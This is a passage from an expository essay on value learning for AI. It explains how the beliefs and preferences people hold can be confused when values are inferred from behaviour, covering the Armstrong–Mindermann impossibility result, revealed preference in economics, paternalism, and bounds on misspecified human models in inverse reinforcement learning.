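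Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved when one agent's latent variable is certain to be translatable into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent's variable must be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent uses, exactly when it meets two conditions. The parts of the observation must be independent of one another given the variable, and each part alone must be enough to work out the variable. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because separate chunks of the gas have nothing else in common and any one of them reveals the temperature. So if a person cares about temperature, a machine with quite different concepts can still compute it from its own. The theorem holds approximately when the conditions do.

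*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this a first answer to the question of whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express. For value learning, the main restriction is that both agents must already agree about the observations in question. The theorem can cover a person and a machine who expect the same things of trees but think about them differently. If a woman expects her grandmother's ghost to knock on the wall at night and the machine doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply.

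### People who have not made up their minds

So far we have assumed that Alice has a definite reward function R, even when it was hard to infer. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argues that people don't have one. In his view, they have partial models that each cover a few features of a situation and contain preferences, such as preferring to be rich rather than poor with everything else held constant. Alice might prefer fast food when she thinks about getting to work on time and the bakery when she thinks about a pleasant morning. If so, neither choice shows a misunderstanding, and she may not yet have an overall preference.

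Suppose a person says she wants money and repeats it when asked if she is sure. A learner that assumes she knows her own reward function has no reason to ask further. On Armstrong's view, it should ask about cases where she would have money without the things that usually go with it, such as being rich when there is nothing to buy and everyone despises her.

Armstrong proposes to collect a person's partial preferences, weight them by how strongly the person holds them, and combine them into one utility function. He describes this as constructing the person's preferences rather than discovering them. He treats preferences that rest on factual mistakes differently. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly expects it to make him happy and respected, the procedure keeps the wishes for happiness and respect and drops the wish for the date. In effect, it estimates what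 he would still want if he were told the truth. To do this, the learner must know which wishes are only means to other wishes, and someone in love might not agree that the date is only a means.

If preferences are unfinished, asking people questions or telling them facts can also change those preferences. Armstrong therefore wants to rely on short hypothetical questions that stay close to the person's present situation, because long conversations could lead the person to almost any preference. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that interaction constructs preferences, so an AI system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose an assistant tells Alice that the door is open and adds a glowing description of the pastries. If she then goes to the bakery, the learner can't be sure that she would have gone if told only that the door was open, so the test is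 most reliable when the message is short and neutral.

### Two ways for values to depend on concepts

Rane and colleagues claim that values depend on concepts, and they extend this claim to what a person "is even capable of valuing". The claim can mean two quite different things.

On one reading, concepts affect only how values show in behaviour. Alice's reward function R covers all the real states, including the ones she hasn't thought about, and a poor understanding makes her pursue it badly. Rane and colleagues' equations express this reading. The test also makes the most sense on this reading, because it assumes that learning the truth changes her beliefs but not her values.

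On the other reading, concepts partly make up the values. Alice's reward function is defined only on the states she can represent. If fairly traded coffee and ordinary coffee are the same thing to her, it assigns them the same reward, and there is no hidden preference for a learner to find. De Blanc's translation gives the same result, because if φ has the same output for two real states, so does U ∘ φ. So if Alice learns about fair trade and starts going to the bakery for that reason, no translation of her old values would have predicted it.

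Tan and colleagues give some support to the second reading when they argue that preferences don't capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. Two women might rank every coffee in town in the same order, one because she cares about fairness and the other because she likes the taste. It would be odd to say that they have the same values, and someone without a concept of fairness could not share the first woman's values.

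Each reading is probably right about some values. One test is whether the new preference follows from the person's old ones together with the facts. If Alice already wanted farmers to earn a decent living, "fair trade" is a short name for something she could have described at length, and learning the term is much like learning that the door is open. Learning to love bitter espresso over several months is different. She may be glad she did, but nothing she wanted beforehand implied that she would like it.

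### Present wishes and better-informed ones

A learner that corrects for misunderstandings has to choose between serving what Alice asks for now and what she would ask for if she understood more. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares this choice to an old one in politics. A delegate does what the voters say, and a trustee does what the trustee thinks is good for them. A machine learning system that imitates people's past choices resembles a delegate, and one that maximises an inferred reward resembles a trustee.

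Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what you prefer face the same choice. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions of this view. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have. Informed preferences are the ones they can form with accurate information and considered judgment. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Actual preferences are a poor guide when they rest on mistakes, as Alice's do. Against ideal preferences, the philosopher Don Loeb objects that a fully informed version of a person would be so different from her that it is hard to see why that version's motives should matter to her good. A common response is to ask what the ideal self would want for the actual one. Fumagalli still considers the ideal version untenable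 and defends the informed one, which is less demanding and allows the amount of information to vary with the choice.

If "values depend on concepts" means only that concepts affect how values are expressed, then Alice's informed wish for the bakery reflects what she already values, and serving it serves her better. If it means that concepts partly make up values, her wishes after learning a new concept may belong to a different set of values. In that case, someone who wants to serve those wishes needs a reason beyond the claim that she had them all along.

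The obvious objection is that serving better-informed wishes is paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) defines this as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, because you believe it will do her good. An assistant that brings Alice bakery coffee when she ordered fast food, because it thinks she would prefer it if she knew better, fits the definition. The assistant might also be wrong about what she would prefer, and some philosophers would object even if it were right. Kantian views, for example, require respecting an adult's decisions however mistaken they seem.

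An assistant that infers Alice's better-informed wish doesn't have to act on it behind her back. It can tell her that the door is open and let her choose. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and you can't warn him because you don't share a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a soft paternalist would allow you to hold him back only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would require you to let him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly held that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may give her information or point out a flaw in her reasoning, but they must respect the voluntary choice she then makes.

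I find this reply convincing for the first three rows of the table, where a sentence is usually enough to correct the mistake and overriding anyone is rarely necessary. It also limits a learner that can always think of another misunderstanding. If Alice hears about the bakery and still orders fast food, the learner could suppose that she doesn't appreciate good pastry, then that she lacks some other concept, and never accept that she likes fast food. Under Feinberg's rule, the learner should stop looking for misunderstandings and bring her the fast food.

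The reply is weaker for the other misunderstandings. Alice already has the information when she gives in to the smell of fries, so an assistant has to help her in some other way, preferably one she agreed to in advance. When she lacks a concept, it is hard even to tell which kind of paternalism is involved. Weak paternalists would correct people's mistakes about facts but not about values. They would stop a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. If concepts partly make up values, teaching Alice about fair trade may correct some of each. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists the questions that remain, including when an AI system may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her longer-term good, and whether individuals, companies or democratic institutions should decide what that good is. Better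 inference can't answer these questions, because two people can agree about what Alice would choose before and after she learns about fair trade and still disagree about which choice the assistant should serve.

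## Whether behaviour alone can separate beliefs from values

An assistant can find out whether Alice misunderstood something by telling her the truth and seeing what she does next. Many value learners can only watch, and two explanations can fit what they see equally well. Suppose a woman walks into a café. She may want coffee and believe the café sells coffee, or she may want tea and believe it sells tea. She is equally likely to walk in under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule, seeing her do so doesn't change the odds between them. A learner that began with odds of three to one in favour of coffee should still have those odds afterwards.

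Suppose a woman walks into a café that sells only coffee. A standard learner assumes that she knows this and infers that she wants coffee. The inference depends on that assumption, because she might also walk in if she wanted tea and thought the café sold it. The learner could wait to see whether she reads the menu and leaves, which would suggest that she wanted tea. But it would still have to assume that she read the menu correctly and didn't leave because of the prices.

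### The same problem in economics

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a practice they call revealed preference analysis. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) points out that most of this research now concerns people who don't know how their choices will turn out. Their choices depend on what they expect as well as on what they want, and many combinations of the two can fit the same data.

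One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer receives some money, say $12, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists took this as evidence that many people prefer fairness. Manski works out what six types of proposer would offer. Some want as much money as possible for themselves, and others care equally about both players, which he represents by multiplying the two payoffs. They also differ in how likely they think the responder is to accept a given offer.

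| Expected chance that the responder accepts c | Offer if the proposer wants money | Offer if the proposer wants fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + c/12, up to a maximum of 1 | $3 | $6 |
| c/(12 − c), up to a maximum of 1 | $6 | $6 |
| c/12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types of proposer offer an even split, and two of those four care only about money. An even offer therefore doesn't show whether the proposer values fairness or fears that a lower offer would be rejected.

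Manski's other example is closer to concept misalignment. Suppose students decide whether to go to college without considering how their ability affects what they would gain from it. A researcher who assumes they do consider this may conclude from their choices that they don't care what college would do for their earnings.

The usual solution in economics is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. This corresponds to assuming that Alice knows the true dynamics. Manski finds rational expectations implausible because a student who wants to know what college is worth faces the same problem as a labour economist, and labour economists disagree about the answer. He recommends asking people how probable they think different outcomes are. If the woman outside the café puts the chance that it sells tea at 2%, she probably isn't going in for tea. This method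 depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately, which Manski assumes in most of his article.

Economists can also infer beliefs from behaviour when they know what someone wants. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this and restricting the form that beliefs could take, the researchers inferred how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances.

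When neither a person's wants nor her beliefs are known, there are far more unknowns than data. In a city with five places and two actions in each, five probabilities describe her behaviour completely, but her rewards take ten numbers and her beliefs about where each action leads take forty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out part of a traveller's situation, the inferred reward can absorb her beliefs and constraints.

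### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from beliefs to everything that connects wants with behaviour. They describe behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function:

π = p(R)

The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of Alice's biases, limits and false beliefs, so it includes the construals from the earlier sections. The learner must find both p and R from π.

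They then suppose that the learner has learned π perfectly, so it can already predict what Alice would do in every state, and more observations cannot help. The only constraint left is that p(R) = π, and they call a pair (p, R) compatible if it meets this constraint.

The requirement doesn't restrict R at all, because a planner that ignores the reward and returns π is compatible with every reward function. This is their first theorem, and they call its proof trivial.

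As an example of compatible pairs, suppose Alice meets only two states, one where the door of the building in front of the bakery is open and one where it is closed but unlocked. She goes to the bakery when the door is open and buys fast food when it is closed. The table gives five explanations. Each pair of numbers gives the reward for going to the bakery, then the reward for going to the fast-food restaurant.

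| Explanation | What the planner does | Reward, door open | Reward, door closed | What a machine maximising the reward would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Picks the best place she thinks she can reach, and takes closed doors to be locked | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Always bakery coffee |
| Indifferent | Ignores the reward and does what Alice does | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bakery coffee if the door is open, fast food if it is closed |
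| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Fast food if the door is open, bakery coffee if it is closed |
| Sensible, negated | Picks the worst place she thinks she can reach, and takes closed doors to be locked | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Always fast food |

All five produce the same behaviour, yet the four with non-zero rewards between them recommend every possible combination of coffees. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The greedy pair rewards Alice for doing whatever she does, and economists know a similar construction. Rawat and Rust note that a researcher can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, log π(a | s).

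### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

Running the planner of the simplest compatible pair on its reward function gives π, so a program for that pair is almost a program for π already. A few more lines turn a program for π into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. In the greedy pair, for example, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the proposed action matches π's and 0 otherwise. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the program for the simplest compatible pair.

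The sensible pair would still be the simplest if the shortest way to generate Alice's behaviour were to simulate what she wants and the mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the simplest one, for several reasons. It has to specify the exact strength of every bias. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is irrational, so choosing one sensible pair adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

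These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but they don't settle whether anything shorter could produce human behaviour, which is complicated too. Similar reasoning would count against using Occam's razor in physics. A theory in which the initial conditions already contain the whole history of the universe, and the laws do nothing, is only slightly longer than the shortest theory of that history. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, objected in a published report that the submitted version made a strong assumption here without justifying it. The authors' reply persuaded the referee to raise the score.

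The negated pair is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible pair produces a program for the negated one, and adding two more reverses the change, so the two programs can differ in length only by a small constant.

Even a small constant can matter. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the sensible pair starts out about a thousand times as likely as its negation. But this advantage comes from the programming language rather than from anything Alice did, and in a language built around minimising losses, the negation could have the advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that simplicity always depends on the language. An artificial language could encode the sensible pair as a single 0. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages,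 in which the few steps that build the degenerate pairs are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a real gap in the proof, but it doesn't help the learner much, because someone designing a language to favour the sensible pair must already know which pair is sensible.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

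### How badly a machine could do

A machine that has to act for Alice without knowing R might hope to find a policy that does reasonably well whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for machines that observe a corrupted reward, to show that no policy does. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best one:

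Reg(π, R) = V\*\_R − V^π\_R

Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

To see why, let R be a reward function for which the best and worst policies differ in expected reward by the largest possible amount, D. The machine's regret under R is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best, and its policy beats the worst by the rest of D. Under −R, the best and worst policies swap places, so the machine's regret is that remainder. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

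If the coffee Alice wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, a machine that picks the wrong one has a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever coffee she wants, half the maximum.

This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including that of someone who consistently does the opposite of what she wants. A learner that considers such people very rare will expect to lose much less. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the learner can't have learned from behaviour alone that they are rare.

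### How much a learner has to assume

Asking Alice what she thinks, or telling her that the door is unlocked, would not rule out the greedy pair. A state can include everything that has happened so far, and π covers every state, so π already includes how she would answer a survey and where she would go after hearing about the door. If she would go to the bakery, the greedy pair can account for this with one more entry in its reward function, a reward of 1 for going to the bakery after someone says that the door is unlocked.

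The learner can count her change of mind as evidence of a misunderstanding only if it assumes that news about a door changes her beliefs and not her wants. This is a very safe assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

A policy leaves out how a person arrives at her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls after her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently. She might want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, reading the code could show which calculation she made. But a reader would have to be sure that a variable called "probability of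 winning" really represented that probability, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

People manage to judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Even one such assumption can rule out many explanations of behaviour. In the maze experiment by Rane and colleagues, the instruction that walkers always pick their preferred goal if they think it is accessible excludes the indifferent planner, the greedy planner's reward for whatever the walker does, and every planner that seeks the worst outcome. The joint learner's model serves the same purpose by assuming that walkers plan almost optimally given what they notice.

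The theorems therefore rule out a method with no assumptions, which few people would want to use anyway. More importantly, they show that a good fit to behaviour is not evidence that the assumptions are right, since all five explanations of Alice's behaviour fit perfectly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward, so that a learner can find out how rewards and behaviour are related. The method still relies on the assumption that this relationship holds for tasks where the reward is unknown.

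Even if we assume that people are roughly rational, we still can't tell what the woman at the café wants or believes. A woman who wants tea and thinks the café sells it is just as rational as one who wants coffee and thinks it sells coffee. We can only tell the two apart in a situation where they would behave differently.

### What varied behaviour can do

One of the three mazes in Rane and colleagues' experiment was such a situation, and removing it shows how much the joint learner depended on it. In the worked illustration, the joint learner ended at about 91% for pink because it observed Alice going there in the third maze.

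Without that walk, it has only her two trips to yellow. Counting both the case in which she sees the notches and the case in which she doesn't, its probability that she prefers pink is

(0.05² + 1) / (0.05² + 1 + 0.95² + 1) ≈ 35%

The reward-only learner assigns pink a probability of about 0.3%. The joint learner, which also models construals, is much less certain of the wrong answer but still assigns yellow a higher probability than pink. This uncertainty is useful if the machine can act on it, for example by asking Alice before ordering for her.

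More walks of the same kind would not give the right answer. After ten mazes in which the notches are the only way to pink, the joint learner's probability that Alice prefers pink would be 38%, and after fifty it would be 48%. The probability rises because even someone who preferred yellow would occasionally go to pink if she saw that she could reach both, so an unbroken run of trips to yellow suggests that Alice sees only one goal she can reach. But it can never pass 50%, since someone who doesn't see the notches goes to yellow whatever she prefers.

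Rawat and Rust cite a more general result from economics, a proof that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics is enough to identify the person's rewards up to a constant. This applies when the learner knows the dynamics the person plans with. If the learner doesn't know them, a new environment may add new false beliefs as well as new evidence. The third maze helped because the joint learner assumed that Alice understood notches the same way in all three. If she might have noticed the notches in one maze and missed them in another, each maze would add another unknown.

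Beliefs can be as hard to infer from behaviour as values. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far an AI agent's behaviour reveals its model of the world, and treats that model as only partly identifiable. It considers all the models that remain possible and works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation.

A learner doesn't always need to separate beliefs from wants. Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every explanation that fits the data. Both explanations of the woman at the café imply that she would also go into an identical one next door if she expected it to have the same menu. But they differ on what she would like someone to bring her at home, which is the kind of question value learning is supposed to answer.

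### Learning from someone who is still learning

People also correct their own misunderstandings with experience, so a machine could wait until they have before inferring their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi, Gould and Russell, examines this case. A person chooses repeatedly and sees the reward for each choice, while a predictor sees only her choices and tries to infer the rewards. The paper compares two assumptions about how the person learns.

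The weaker assumption is that she has no regret in the long run. Over T choices, she loses at most f(T) in total reward by not always choosing the best action, and f(T)/T shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then find her best action by guessing that it is the one she took last. When she faces the same choice each time and rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on this guess loses at most 1 + f(T) in total.

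But the predictor can't learn how much Alice values anything else. Suppose she orders an espresso every morning. Perhaps an espresso is worth 1 to her and every other drink is worth nothing, or she likes all the drinks equally. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case, so no predictor can be right in both. Its worst-case total error therefore grows in proportion to T. If the café runs out of espresso, her past orders don't show whether any other drink will do.

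The stronger assumption is that she keeps making Boltzmann-rational mistakes while her estimates of the rewards approach the true values. Her mistakes then carry information, because she chooses a slightly worse drink more often than a much worse one. The predictor counts how often she picks each action and reverses the Boltzmann formula:

difference in value between a and b = (1/β) × log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

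If Alice settles into choosing the bakery 71% of the time and the fast-food restaurant 29% of the time, and β is 1, the inferred difference in value is 0.9. This is correct for the city with five places, where the bakery was worth 1.8 to her and fast food 0.9. The paper proves that if the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of T, the predictor's average error also shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when she almost never picks one of the options, and it requires the predictor to know β.

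Both assumptions require Alice's misunderstanding to fade, at least where it affects what she gets. But she sees rewards only for the actions she takes, so if she thinks the door is locked and never tries it, nothing corrects her. The people who kept ignoring notches after the notches had become shortcuts were in much the same position. The guarantees don't cover people in this position, and a predictor that copies Alice's last choice will keep sending her to the fast-food restaurant.

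## How large the error in inferred values can be

A predictor that keeps sending Alice to the fast-food restaurant costs her 0.9 per trip in the small city, the difference in value between the two coffees. Rane and colleagues argue that ignoring someone's construal can cost much more. They compare a learner that assumes the person planned with the true dynamics T and a learner that uses her construal T̃. By the formula they quote, the total rewards that the two learners earn in the real task differ by at most

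γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

|R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The last factor is the mismatch between the two sets of dynamics. For one action in one state, it adds up the differences between the true and the imagined probability of each next state, and the formula uses the largest such total in the task. If Alice thinks an unlocked door is locked, she expects to stay on the corner with probability 1, when in fact she would end up inside with probability 1. The mismatch is then 2, the largest possible. The square is there because a false belief about a move can do harm every time the person makes the move, and each time it can affect all the rewards that follow.

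### What the bound allows

The formula comes from *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which addresses a different situation, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations in a car that handles differently. The expert actually acts in an environment with dynamics that differ from the learner's, and its behavior is optimal there. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state, and picks the most random policy that reproduces these frequencies exactly in its own environment. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the state.

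The theorem doesn't directly cover Alice, because she acts in the real city and only plans with a wrong map of it, but a similar bound holds. Replacing T with T̃ changes the value of any policy by at most the amount the formula gives. This applies to both the policy Alice follows and the best one, so she loses at most twice that amount, and so does a learner that reproduces her visits. If the expert makes random errors, as people do in most IRL models, Viano and colleagues' own bound has an additional term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)³.

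The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and one move that the person wholly misunderstands, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 2 = 180. But a policy that earns 1 on every move forever has a value of 10, and one that always earns −1 has a value of −10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The bound is therefore informative here only if the mismatch is below about 0.22, which means that the person misplaces less than about 11% of the probability on every move. For the small city, where the largest reward is 2, the formula gives 360, while Alice's actual loss is 0.9.

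Both papers call the bound tight. Viano and colleagues support this with an example that has a start, a good place worth 1 per move and a bad place worth −1 per move, and nobody can leave either place. The expert always heads for the good place. If the expert still lands in the bad place 10% of the time, but such failures never happen in the learner's world, the learner matches the expert's record by deliberately walking into the bad place 10% of the time. Its loss is 1.8, while the bound is 18. The loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, as the bound does, but at a tenth of the rate.

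An upper bound doesn't show that losses ever come close to it, and this one is mostly larger than the greatest possible loss. The evidence that ignoring a construal leads to wrong values comes from Rane and colleagues' maze simulation, and the bound adds little to it.

As a remedy, Viano and colleagues propose training the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst available move. In their gridworlds, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method declined much less. The robust method did slightly worse than the standard one when there was little mismatch, and someone has to guess in advance how strong the opponent should be.

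### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Instead of bounding the damage, one can ask which errors in a human model do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a human model as a planner that turns rewards into a policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The person's behaviour comes from a model g, and the learner assumes a model f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward function R_h that explains everything it sees:

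f(R_h) = g(R\*)

Here R\* is the true reward function. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. Skalse and Abate add conditions to exclude odd cases. For instance, f must be able to explain any behaviour that g can produce.

R_h and R\* are equivalent under the weaker of two standards if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger if they rank all policies in the same order. The stronger standard matters when the best option is unavailable and the machine has to find the next best.

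| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | None | None, and the order may be wrong even if the model is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if in every state the person sometimes takes each action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | Some, but they are hard to describe | A wrong weight on the bonus |

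The entry for optimal policies in the Boltzmann row is the most useful. A Boltzmann learner can be badly wrong about how often people make mistakes, and which ones, and still infer what would be best for them. It can fail when a misunderstanding leads a person to usually choose a worse action. Alice's error is of this kind, because she prefers the bakery but usually takes the street.

Skalse and Abate also prove that practically no sensible model is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics, even under the weaker standard. But the proof treats any difference in the optimal policies as a failure. They expected that if the learner's discount rate and dynamics were nearly right, its answer would "presumably" be nearly right too.

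### Why nearly right may not be enough

A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the two standards with a distance between reward functions. To calculate it, they remove everything from each reward function that doesn't affect how it ranks policies, scale what is left to a standard size, and compare the results. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart. If the learner's γ or T is even slightly wrong, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

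One of their examples shows why. A walker on a grid believes that the ground is slippery. If she steps right, she expects to land directly to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right, with equal probability, and similarly for the other directions. In fact the ground is firm, and every step goes straight. With numbers filled in, two possible reward functions are:

| Where she lands | Reward function A | Reward function B |
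|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On slippery ground, a step right would be worth 1 on average under A, and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. The averages also agree for the other three directions, so she behaves the same way whether she has A or B. But on firm ground she never lands on a diagonal, so going right is better under A and going left is better under B. A and B are therefore at distance 1, and whatever the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them.

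A better model of the human wouldn't solve this. Even if the learner's model included her belief that the ground was slippery, it couldn't distinguish A from B using her behaviour, because she plans for a world in which the difference doesn't matter.

The example also needs unusual preferences, and they become more unusual as the error shrinks. If the walker expects to slip diagonally only 2% of the time, B has to reward a diagonal slide to the right with 99 instead of 2 to keep the averages equal. A wrong discount rate works the same way. Someone with γ = 0.9 is indifferent to a bonus of 900 now followed by a penalty of 1,000 one move later, since 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. At γ = 0.89, the bonus and penalty together are worth 10, which can outweigh everything else she wants. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the learner to plausible reward functions might avoid the problem, but that the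 true one must then be among them. It seems safe enough to exclude reward functions that value an accidental slide 99 times as much as an ordinary step.

They also prove that the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models offer no guarantee if the observed policy is slightly off, as it always is when a learner estimates it from limited data. Someone who slightly prefers the bakery behaves almost the same as someone with the opposite preference, who slightly prefers fast food. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't help, because a reward function can include large rewards that affect no choice, such as a fixed bonus for every move, and still contain only a weak preference between the bakery and fast food.

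### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they first show that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred values. Their learner picks the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely under its human model. They measure the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies differ more. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose policy has almost zero divergence from the learner's model in every state, and for whom the recorded actions were the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred parameters is still more than half the largest possible.

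In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether she likes low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The learner sees one choice, 0.9, and infers that she likes high numbers. But if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to pick a number within a tiny window around 0.9. If the window is a trillionth of the range, she still picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so this hardly changes her overall behaviour. But when she does pick a number in the window, she almost certainly likes low numbers.

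Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial, and they are right not to worry much about it. It works only if the quirk occurs exactly where the data fall, and a person with that quirk would hardly ever pick 0.9001.

They then prove that the error stays proportionate if both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies

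Roughly, log-concavity means that once raising a reward has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. "Strongly" means that the probability of each action must also respond to θ, and c measures how sharply. For false beliefs about dynamics, the divergence is provably at most 2|A| × |R|max / (1 − γ)² times the mismatch, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and the numbers used earlier, this comes to 800, so the bound can be large even though it is proportional to the mismatch.

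The theorem doesn't cover Alice. If she hasn't noticed the door, she takes the street whatever she prefers, so her behaviour at the corner doesn't depend on θ and no positive c satisfies the condition. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that violates it, and they warn that relying on the bound where it fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference".

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the condition mostly unexamined, assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and measure error in the wrong way. If someone values going right at 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the distance on Skalse and Abate's scale may be 1. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because a machine may later use the reward in an unknown environment, and some environments would magnify any disagreement. Both measures are defensible,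 because a reversed preference is a complete failure if nothing else is at stake, but a machine that reverses only faint preferences does little harm.

Hong and colleagues looked for signs of sudden failure in their experiments and found none. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the learner had to infer. People who underestimated their chance of slipping went for the goal too readily, and short-sighted people settled for the waypoint. The error in the inferred value rose with the size of the bias, but it grew more slowly than the divergence. Results were similar in the game Lunar Lander, where simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning.

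Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Most failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which could mislead a learner about where they meant to land. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of human models that mixed the imitation with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the share of imitation grew. This is encouraging, but each model in the series improved on the last in every respect at once, so the result doesn't show that correcting one bias while leaving another in place would also reduce the error.

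### Mistakes that reveal preferences

So far, people's errors have only made inference harder. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that errors can also help, if the learner knows about them. They started from the equation that defines the value of acting optimally and changed one part at a time:

V(s) = max over a of Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

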